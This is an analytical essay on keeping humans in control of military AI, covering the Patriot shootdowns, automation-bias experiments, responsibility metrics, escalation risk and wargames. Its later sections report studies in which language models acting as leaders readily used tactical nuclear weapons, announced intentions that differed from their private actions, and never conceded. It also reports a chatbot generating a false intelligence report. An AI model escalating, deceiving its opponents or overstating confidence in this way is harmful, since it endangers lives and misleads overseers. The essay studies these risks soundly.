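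With a human in the loop and the same chances, a wrongful attack goes ahead only if the operator notices the request, wrongly judges it justified, and approves it in time. That happens in 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14 percent, of cases, so requiring approval prevents 86 percent of wrongful attacks. But if the operator judges justified attacks equally well, only 21 percent of those would go ahead. A commander hunting missile trucks might accept that, but a ship that fired at only a fifth of incoming missiles would probably sink.

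These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to doubt that supervisors will reliably notice problems. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot air-defense system for the US Army for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then suddenly taking over. A general described a Patriot crew's day to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators lose track of the situation while the software does the work, so they are slower to notice a problem and decide how to respond.

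### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first, on March 22, 2003, was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar display showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

In its summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence reports that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is about twelve times the five-second minimum delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

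Haste was only part of the problem. The Tornado carried equipment that answered coded radio queries to show that it was friendly, but this had failed without its crew knowing. The battery could have queried the aircraft in a second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded that code. The battery's software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado.

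After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

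The standby setting had kept a human in the loop, but the officer unintentionally removed that protection by giving an order without knowing or remembering what it would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each shot. This made another shootdown less likely. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

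The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements. The software could have been right nearly all the time and still produced that record. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong half the time.

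The board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and a probable ninth. It considered the largely automatic procedures suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is difficult to measure in real battles, so researchers have tested it in surveys. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to compare features such as the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

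The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more careful. But switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, even without a time limit, which is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept advice.

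Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Across all trials in those rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

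Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that distrust of AI was more common than excessive trust, but the figure probably overstates the distrust. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change.

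Human control can make the result worse when operators distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The experiments show that excessive trust varies between groups and is not inevitable, but they provide little evidence about decisions at machine speed. The harder and easier rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having less time. The cadets also took a survey with a median time of 12 minutes, under very different conditions from a night shift in a war. The advice in the experiment was often wrong, while a good military system is right most of the time. Kahn and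 colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-trust consistently accurate automation more than automation whose accuracy varies. Real operators may therefore be less alert than the cadets.

### How much does the person contribute?

Even an unbiased operator may have little influence on what a weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring that influence by how well an observer who knew only the machine's conclusions could predict whether the weapon attacks. If the observer could always predict it, the operator has contributed nothing.

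For a weapon that classifies objects and then leaves the decision to an operator, the human share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is whether the weapon attacks, and *Y* is the machine's classification. The entropy of *Z*, *H*(*Z*), measures how uncertain the outcome is before the classification is known. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The share ranges from 0, when the operator always follows the machine, to 1, when the decision is independent of the classification.

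For example, suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. If the operator overrules one label in ten, equally often in each direction, the human share is 47 percent. If the operator overrules only one in a hundred, it falls to 8 percent. The share measures how much influence a person has, not whether that influence is good, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 percent.

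Douer and Meyer then calculate the human share for a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has an independent source of information about each object. They use a standard measure of detection sensitivity to compare how well the person and the machine distinguish targets from other objects. The human share drops below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than three times as high. It is usually sensible for such an operator to agree with the machine.

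The human share can be larger when the operator and the software's designers weigh mistakes differently. In one of the paper's examples, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and the share is below 10 percent if operator and designers weigh mistakes similarly but 40 or 50 percent if they weigh them very differently. An operator who cares much more about avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did would overrule the machine more often, even knowing that it is more sensitive.

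Douer and Meyer's model gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. They use this to argue that the distinction can matter less than people think, but the scores match because the model leaves out time and assumes the operator always decides and acts before it is too late. The calculation of the 21 percent veto shows how much the distinction matters when the operator doesn't always act in time.

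A low score is also a poor reason to remove the operator. In the earlier example, an operator who overruled the machine once in 10,000 decisions would have a share of about 0.15 percent, even if that one decision prevented a war. The score is more useful as a warning against misplaced blame. If an operator has almost no influence on the outcome, a military that holds them responsible for every wrongful attack is protecting the people who designed and deployed the weapon.

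Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the military loses much of the speed it wanted if a reviewer repeats the AI's work, but that there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. ResQu suggests a way around this dilemma, because a person contributes most by bringing information the machine lacks. A reviewer could use the available seconds to check live video for people standing beside a truck, rather than classifying the truck again.

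### Mistakes that more seconds would not fix

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes the account given by CNN's four sources.

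An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

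People made every decision, and no autonomous weapon was involved. They had more than seconds to decide, since a boarding takes much longer to prepare than an interception. The difficulty was that the chatbot's guess looked like an ordinary intelligence report. Asking where the claim came from helped, though another minute spent reading it probably would not have. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that US agencies use different AI tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying the tools' output.

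Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but CNN's account doesn't explain why the analyst believed the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their information was. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the information came from.

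The Minab strike is harder to classify. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating thinks outdated data in Maven was the likely cause. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports that also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

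Whether more time would have saved the school depends on which explanation is right. If the only information on the screen was an old record of a military building, a reviewer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. If someone ignored a warning because there were 999 other targets that day, a slower pace might have saved the school. Both explanations could be true, because getting a recent picture takes time and people in a hurry are less likely to ask for one.

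Opaque software causes similar problems when time is short. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, and some people want AI to detect launches sooner so that leaders have longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers would still have to check the alarm, since even a very accurate system sometimes errs and officers can't tell from its overall accuracy whether a particular alarm is real. Checking is slower if nobody can explain why the software raised the alarm. If the AI detected a launch two minutes sooner but checking took three minutes longer, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

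### Comparing the remedies

Giving each operator fewer targets is the most direct remedy for haste. At five minutes per target, a military would need ten reviewers to handle 120 targets an hour. If it has fewer, it could limit the software to twelve proposals an hour per reviewer. Limiting the software is cheaper but means fewer strikes, so commanders have to stop rewarding staff for the number of targets they approve.

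A second reviewer for each target can also help. If one reviewer with enough time catches 42 percent of wrongful attacks, as in the earlier example, two who fail independently would catch 66 percent. But if both look at the same outdated picture, they'll probably make the same mistake. The second reviewer would be more useful with a different source of information.

Better displays can address bad data, which extra reviewers often can't. A display could show when a satellite took an image, which claims came from a chatbot, and which checks nobody has made. In the Tornado case, it could have warned the crew that the battery lacked one of its identification codes, so the aircraft's failure to answer was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. The West Point experiment offers some evidence that such information helps. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser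 had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. In the comparison group from the public, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so users may need training to use the information.

Displays have limits too. Software can report high confidence and be wrong, especially in situations its designers did not foresee. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. The designs that work best encourage users to verify the answer, which an officer with 1.25 seconds can't do.

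Training is promising but easy to overrate. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that training caused them. Hawley recommends practicing with difficult and ambiguous cases instead of memorized drills, so that crews learn when the system is likely to be wrong. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot operators to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes kept happening when tests departed from the script. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became truly skilled. Better training might have prevented the misunderstanding of the order in the F-18 case, but it would not have fixed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment.

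Limits set in advance are the best remedy when an attack leaves no time for judgment. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for aircraft returning to base, which would have protected the Tornado without requiring the missile crew to recognize it. The British inquiry wanted the software's description of anti-radiation missiles narrowed to the threat from Iraq. A time limit can also protect against old information, for instance by canceling approval for a strike if the latest image of the target is more than a few hours old.

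Like any judgment made before launch, these limits work less well where civilians can enter the area later, and planners can get them wrong. The Tornado was following its published return route and speed, but nobody had properly accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions when planning the route. Even so, when eight fast missiles are approaching a ship, carefully chosen limits and automatic fire are safer than asking an officer to approve each shot in 1.25 seconds. Hawley, who is more skeptical of automation than most who have worked on it, also accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack.

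## Does machine speed cause escalation?

Automatic fire may save a ship from eight fast missiles, but it can also widen a war. If the ship's software mistakes a patrol plane for a missile, the ship shoots it down and kills the crew, and the government that sent the plane has to decide how to respond. A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads, for example when two navies go from firing warning shots to sinking each other's ships. Escalation is inadvertent when someone acts deliberately but does not intend to escalate. People who want to slow autonomous weapons in a crisis believe machine speed makes escalation more likely, but they propose several mechanisms.

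### Four routes from speed to escalation

Suppose two rival navies send armed drone boats to patrol the same strait. Machine speed could turn the patrols into a war in four ways.

Autonomous boats on rival sides could react to each other's moves. One boat might swerve to avoid a fishing net, a rival boat might classify the turn as an attack and fire, and the boats around them might join in. Scharre and others fear this kind of escalation, called a flash war by analogy with the 2010 flash crash. Researchers could test whether speed causes it by running two systems built by separate teams against each other many times, changing only their reaction times. If speed does cause escalation, the systems will fight more when they react faster. Records from a real clash could also help if both sides' systems had logged what they detected and when they fired.

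Machine speed could deprive leaders of the time they need to think. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. AI software managing the battle reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China's leaders might then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether they were under nuclear attack.

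A good test of whether time pressure causes escalation would give similar teams of officials the same information but different amounts of time. Past crises are a poor substitute because leaders who were short of time were often short of information too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo after American depth charges hit his vessel. He could not contact Moscow, and his isolation explains the near-launch at least as well as time pressure does.

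One navy could also strike first because it fears losing quickly, as in Altmann and Sauer's example of two drone swarms. Similarly, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away if the United States used AI so much better than China that it might rapidly win a war over Taiwan. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related concern, that AI could trigger inadvertent escalation by changing how states perceive the balance of power. A first strike out of fear, however, is deliberate and can come before any autonomous weapon has fired. The best evidence that speed leads to such strikes would be war plans or testimony in which leaders gave the enemy's speed as their reason for striking early.

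Finally, machines could miss signals of restraint. Suppose one navy stops its boats five kilometers short of the other's and turns off its own targeting radars. An officer would probably recognize an attempt to calm things down, but software designed only to detect approaching weapons might not. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argues that an AI pursuing predefined goals may overlook chances to de-escalate even when it works as intended. Researchers could test this by comparing how officers and software respond to the same gestures. Slowing the software would not enable it to recognize the gesture, but it could give a person time to notice that the other side is holding back before the exchange is over.

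### RAND's 2020 wargame

The most direct evidence about speed comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In a wargame, people play the commanders or governments in an imagined conflict and deal with the results of their choices. RAND used this one to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation in conventional conflicts. Players could choose between different autonomy settings for their systems, and RAND reports that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

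The players also chose different degrees of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The logic is that of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window to prove that he can't swerve. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applied this logic to the Cuban Missile Crisis in a 2019 paper that Keating summarizes. President Kennedy could have programmed ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to run his blockade. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would order an attack might have taken the program more seriously. But Kennedy would have had to trust the software with every ambiguous encounter at sea, and Horowitz thinks that militaries in a crisis greatly value keeping control over decisions.

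A software setting is also much harder to see than a steering wheel lying in the road. A rival would have to believe an announcement, or infer the setting from how quickly the weapons fired, and by then it would be too late to back down. Even if the rival did back down, the weapons might attack anyway if they failed to recognize it.

One wargame can show that a chain of events is possible and that sensible people's choices can lead to it, but not how often this would happen in real crises. It also can't measure the effect of speed, because that requires knowing how the same players would have fared in the same crisis with slower weapons. The result also depends partly on the designers' assumptions about how future weapons will behave. If they assume frequent misidentification, the game will produce more accidental clashes.

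RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends games with additional scenarios. It also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This warning has weaker support than the finding about speed, because RAND lists it as an implication for deterrence and not as an insight from the game.

### An accident in the Taiwan Strait

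The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a briefing for players, describes a game set in 2026 about an AI-enabled ship defense. After large Chinese exercises around Taiwan, the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts toward the strait. Chinese maritime militia boats maneuver dangerously close to the American ships, and some fire light weapons at a helicopter without hurting anyone. The American crews are overworked, and their existing defenses can't respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats.

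The carrier group's commander asks to use a new AI system that links the defenses of all the ships, distinguishes friends from enemies and decides which targets to fire on first. It can wait for a person's approval before using force, or it can act fully autonomously. According to the briefing, full autonomy would increase combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent because the system can engage targets faster. The players take the roles of senior US officials and recommend to the president whether and how to use the system. Because the president ranks protecting American service members first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation of the crisis third, players have a reason to choose full autonomy.

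In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) analyzed games played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. By the second half of each game, the president has turned the system on, whatever the players recommended, and it has misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The players then choose a response. The researchers randomly varied the system's claimed accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. In their tests, neither claimed accuracy nor training had a significant effect on the experts' choices, but China's attitude did.

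After the misfire, teams that had been aggressive earlier in the game had an estimated 94 percent chance of choosing an aggressive response, compared with 65 percent for teams that had first tried to de-escalate. The accident may have pushed some teams in the second group toward aggression, but the size of that effect is unknown because there was no version of the game in which the weapon worked properly.

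Keating played the Chinese side in a fall 2025 session. His team's system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. If that meant it identified 19 of every 20 objects correctly, it would misidentify ten in a strait with 200 ships and aircraft. Every group in the session kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The script still required the system to malfunction and kill Americans. Over the following days, American politicians and media called for retaliation, and US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy.

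The accident is scripted, so the game can't show how likely a misfire is or whether full autonomy makes one more likely. It is better suited to studying what people do after an accident. The escalation in Keating's session took days and came from political decisions, not from machines reacting to each other. Speed could still contribute to a crisis like this, because a weapon may misfire before anyone can stop it, but political leaders would then have time to prevent a war.

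The players' caution is encouraging but limited evidence. They were in a conference room in Washington, where nobody would die if they waited, and a captain with missiles approaching might choose differently.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. A Stanford HAI brief on the study described the models' behavior as escalatory and difficult to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025. Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, now well out of date, simulate teams in the Taiwan game. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist"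 or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the models' choices.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

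In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting their forces on alert. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and Claude in 86 percent. These weapons have a more limited military purpose than those aimed at an enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones to simulate accidents.

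Payne's results on deadlines are more relevant to the fear of losing than to the loss of deliberation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a fixed number of turns, after which a losing side had no chance to recover. It didn't give the model fewer seconds to think about each move. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios. Claude's typical peak level of escalation was about the same with and without a deadline.

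The games offer some support for the idea that machines miss or misread restraint. None of the models ever used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. In one game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat and did not carry it out. Claude, which was close to winning, took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated again and won. People make such mistakes too, and Payne did not run the games with human players, so the results can't show that models are worse than people.

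Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 about escalation in a crisis. On those 76 questions, each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

Payne's results differ partly because his models had many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. If a model had a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so at least once in 28 percent of sixteen-turn games, still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games. The presence of an opponent, the different options or the models' goals may explain the rest of the gap.

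An AI's goals may greatly affect whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

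Changing a model's instructions or settings can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model. Asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its answers less random reduced the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims, so the changes may have made the model worse at protecting the countries' interests.

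Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. This is plausible, but it does not explain why League and Dawson's players became so much more aggressive when only Red's goal changed.

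A simulation's design can also add to the escalation. Rivera and colleagues used a language model to work out the consequences of the countries' actions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that models used this way determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. For example, if the model describes a naval patrol as a provocation, the crisis worsens before the next player moves.

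### From a simulated leader to a weapon

A language model playing a president reads a description of a crisis, considers both sides' reputations and aims, and chooses a strategy. The software in a drone boat may follow a much simpler rule, such as firing if an object is approaching, matches a known type of missile and is less than five kilometers away. This rule doesn't depend on whether the enemy is about to back down. If the boat fires too readily, engineers can shorten the distance or require two sensors to agree.

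GPT-5.2's aggression near a deadline is therefore no reason to expect the boat to fire sooner. Likewise, a model that never chooses nuclear war in a game might be very bad at telling a fishing boat from a missile boat. The best way to study a firing rule is to test it against realistic sensor data and other weapons' firing rules. If a military used a language model to direct its drones, the simulations would be somewhat more relevant, but testing the model in that job would still be better.

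The simulations are more useful for judging AI advisers. According to Keating, the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly uses ChatGPT to help with command decisions. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. A hurried officer who asks once could get a very different recommendation from one who has time to ask again. This is a modest reason to think haste is dangerous, although none of these experiments tested how people use the advice under time pressure.

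### Reasons to think speed matters less

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that stability between nuclear powers depends mainly on secure second-strike forces. These are nuclear weapons, such as missiles on hidden submarines, that would survive an enemy's attack and could strike back. A president who is confident that these weapons would survive doesn't have to launch within minutes of an alarm. The enemy also has little to gain from a surprise attack, however fast its weapons are. Horowitz thinks that many warnings about AI and stability rest on overly negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty.

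This argument is strong for nuclear war between countries with large, well-hidden arsenals, but it applies less to how a conventional war starts. Two drone fleets could still fight in the Taiwan Strait while both countries' submarines were safe, and some leaders might take more risks at sea because they did not expect a nuclear war. Acton's concern also remains, since China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons over a conventional defeat even if its arsenal were secure. Horowitz's argument depends on arsenals staying hidden, and AI could help countries find submarines and mobile missiles. Keating adds that AI could make it easier to kill an enemy's leaders, which might lead a ruler such as Kim Jong Un to consider using nuclear weapons.

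Physical limits also slow a war. A destroyer at 30 knots needs about nine hours to cover 500 kilometers. If software gives the order to sail ten minutes sooner than a person would have, that saves only about 2 percent of the travel time. A jet at 900 kilometers an hour covers the same distance in 33 minutes, which is often enough time for a phone call between governments. Before a war can spread to a new region, someone usually has to move troops, fuel and ammunition there. These limits help much less when hostile forces are already close together and a missile can arrive in about a minute.

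Leaders may also feel less pressure to retaliate when only machines are lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump planned to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. One president's decision can't establish a general rule, but the reasoning would probably appeal to other leaders. But an attacker who expects little response may be more willing to shoot, and RAND concluded from its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Replacing crews with drones could therefore lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to start a war. That benefit disappears if the drones kill people, as the ship defense does in the Hoover game.

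Automation can give leaders more time. If a ship's defenses automatically destroy an incoming missile, the captain does not have to decide immediately whether to bomb the launcher, and the government can take a day to consider its response. If the missile sinks the ship, the public may demand revenge within hours. Software that detects attacks sooner can also help, but Amoroso and colleagues warn that officers may use up the extra minutes checking the alarm.

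Whether automation gives leaders more time overall depends on what each side automates. Faster defenses can let one country wait without giving the other less time. Faster attacks, like the one in Herzog's scenario, leave the other side's leaders less time to think. A very good defense can have that effect too, if an enemy fears that the defended country could attack without suffering retaliation.

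Keating writes that the short war between India and Pakistan in 2025 was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-enhanced weapons. Misinformation flooded social media and pushed both countries toward more aggressive positions, but the war remained limited. AI-enhanced weapons therefore do not always cause uncontrollable escalation. The case is weaker evidence about lethal autonomous weapons, because not every AI-enhanced weapon chooses its own targets.

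### Where speed matters most

In missile defense, speed is often unavoidable, and destroying a missile on its way to a ship is unlikely to escalate a conflict by itself. The danger is that the defense hits the wrong target. The Patriot crews in 2003 shot down aircraft from their own side, so no enemy had a reason to retaliate. But if a ship's automatic defense shot down a Chinese patrol plane near Taiwan, China might retaliate. The Hoover game suggests that leaders would then have days to limit the damage, provided the defense did not keep firing.

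The main concern in nuclear warning is that leaders will lose time to think. Petrov's false alarm shows why officers need time to doubt their computers. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to affect the warnings and advice leaders receive than to launch a missile by itself. No good experimental evidence shows how much losing a few minutes increases the risk, but a mistake would be so disastrous that even a small increase matters. Horowitz's remedy is most useful here, because a leader with secure forces can wait until the facts are clear.

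In cyber operations, two automated systems could exchange many attacks before anyone noticed. The risk of escalation depends on how they respond. Blocking an intruder or disconnecting a network is unlikely to provoke anyone, but attacking the suspected intruder's networks could hit the wrong country, because tracing an attack reliably can take days. The fear of a cyber flash war rests mostly on the comparison with trading programs. Rivera and colleagues included a cyberattack in one of their scenarios, but their language models acted as governments over two simulated weeks, not as network defenses reacting within milliseconds.

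Machine speed itself is most likely to cause escalation when drones face each other at sea. Hostile boats and aircraft can be within a few kilometers of each other, so each side may have only seconds to fire before it loses its weapons. With no sailors aboard, an attacker has less reason to hesitate, and a crowded strait contains many objects that a drone could misidentify. RAND's game supports the concern that fast autonomous systems could widen such a conflict without anyone intending it, although one game can't show how likely this is. The fear of losing quickly is also strong here, but the evidence for this is mainly the reasoning of experts such as Acton and, more weakly, results from Payne's language models. A navy could test the danger by running its drones' software against a simulated rival at several reaction times, using the rules of engagement it would apply in a real crisis.

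## Can slowing work if an opponent stays fast?

Even if such a test shows that a navy's drone boats start fewer unwanted fights when they react more slowly, the navy may keep them fast, because a rival that doesn't slow down could win a real battle. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Scharre and Horowitz from CNAS, Scharre's research institute, describes how Robert Work raised this problem as US deputy secretary of defense. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

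### What each side gains from speed

Suppose two rival navies each set their drones to react either fast or slowly. The table gives invented scores for one navy, and the other's scores follow the same pattern.

| This navy's choice | Opponent is slow | Opponent is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 |

A navy scores one point more by choosing speed, whatever its opponent does. Both navies therefore choose speed and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, in their essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, use the same game to explain why software built to win battles might take escalating steps that each look best in isolation but leave both sides worse off.

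Now suppose that using fast weapons against a slow opponent could start a war that neither government wants, and that this risk lowers the 4 to 2. Slowness is now better against a slow opponent (3 versus 2), but speed is still better against a fast one (1 versus 0). Mutual slowness is now stable, because neither navy gains by speeding up alone, but mutual speed is stable too. If a navy believes its opponent will be slow with probability *p*, slowness is worth 3*p* on average and speed is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowness is better when *p* is above one half.

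An unwanted war would also hurt the slow side, and one could break out between two fast forces. Subtracting two points from those outcomes too leaves the threshold at one half. The threshold is higher if a slow navy would lose most of its fleet to a fast one. If that outcome scores −3 instead of 0, a navy needs to be more than 80 percent sure that its opponent will be slow too.

Even a small risk of war can change the payoffs if the war would be bad enough. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with an 87 percent chance of success, unaware that it also has a 1 percent chance of escalating the conflict. If the resulting war would take 200 points off the payoff, that 1 percent chance lowers the payoff from 4 to 2. But the commander would still act as if it were 4. A government that doubts that speed causes escalation would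 do the same, and the evidence is not yet strong enough to persuade it.

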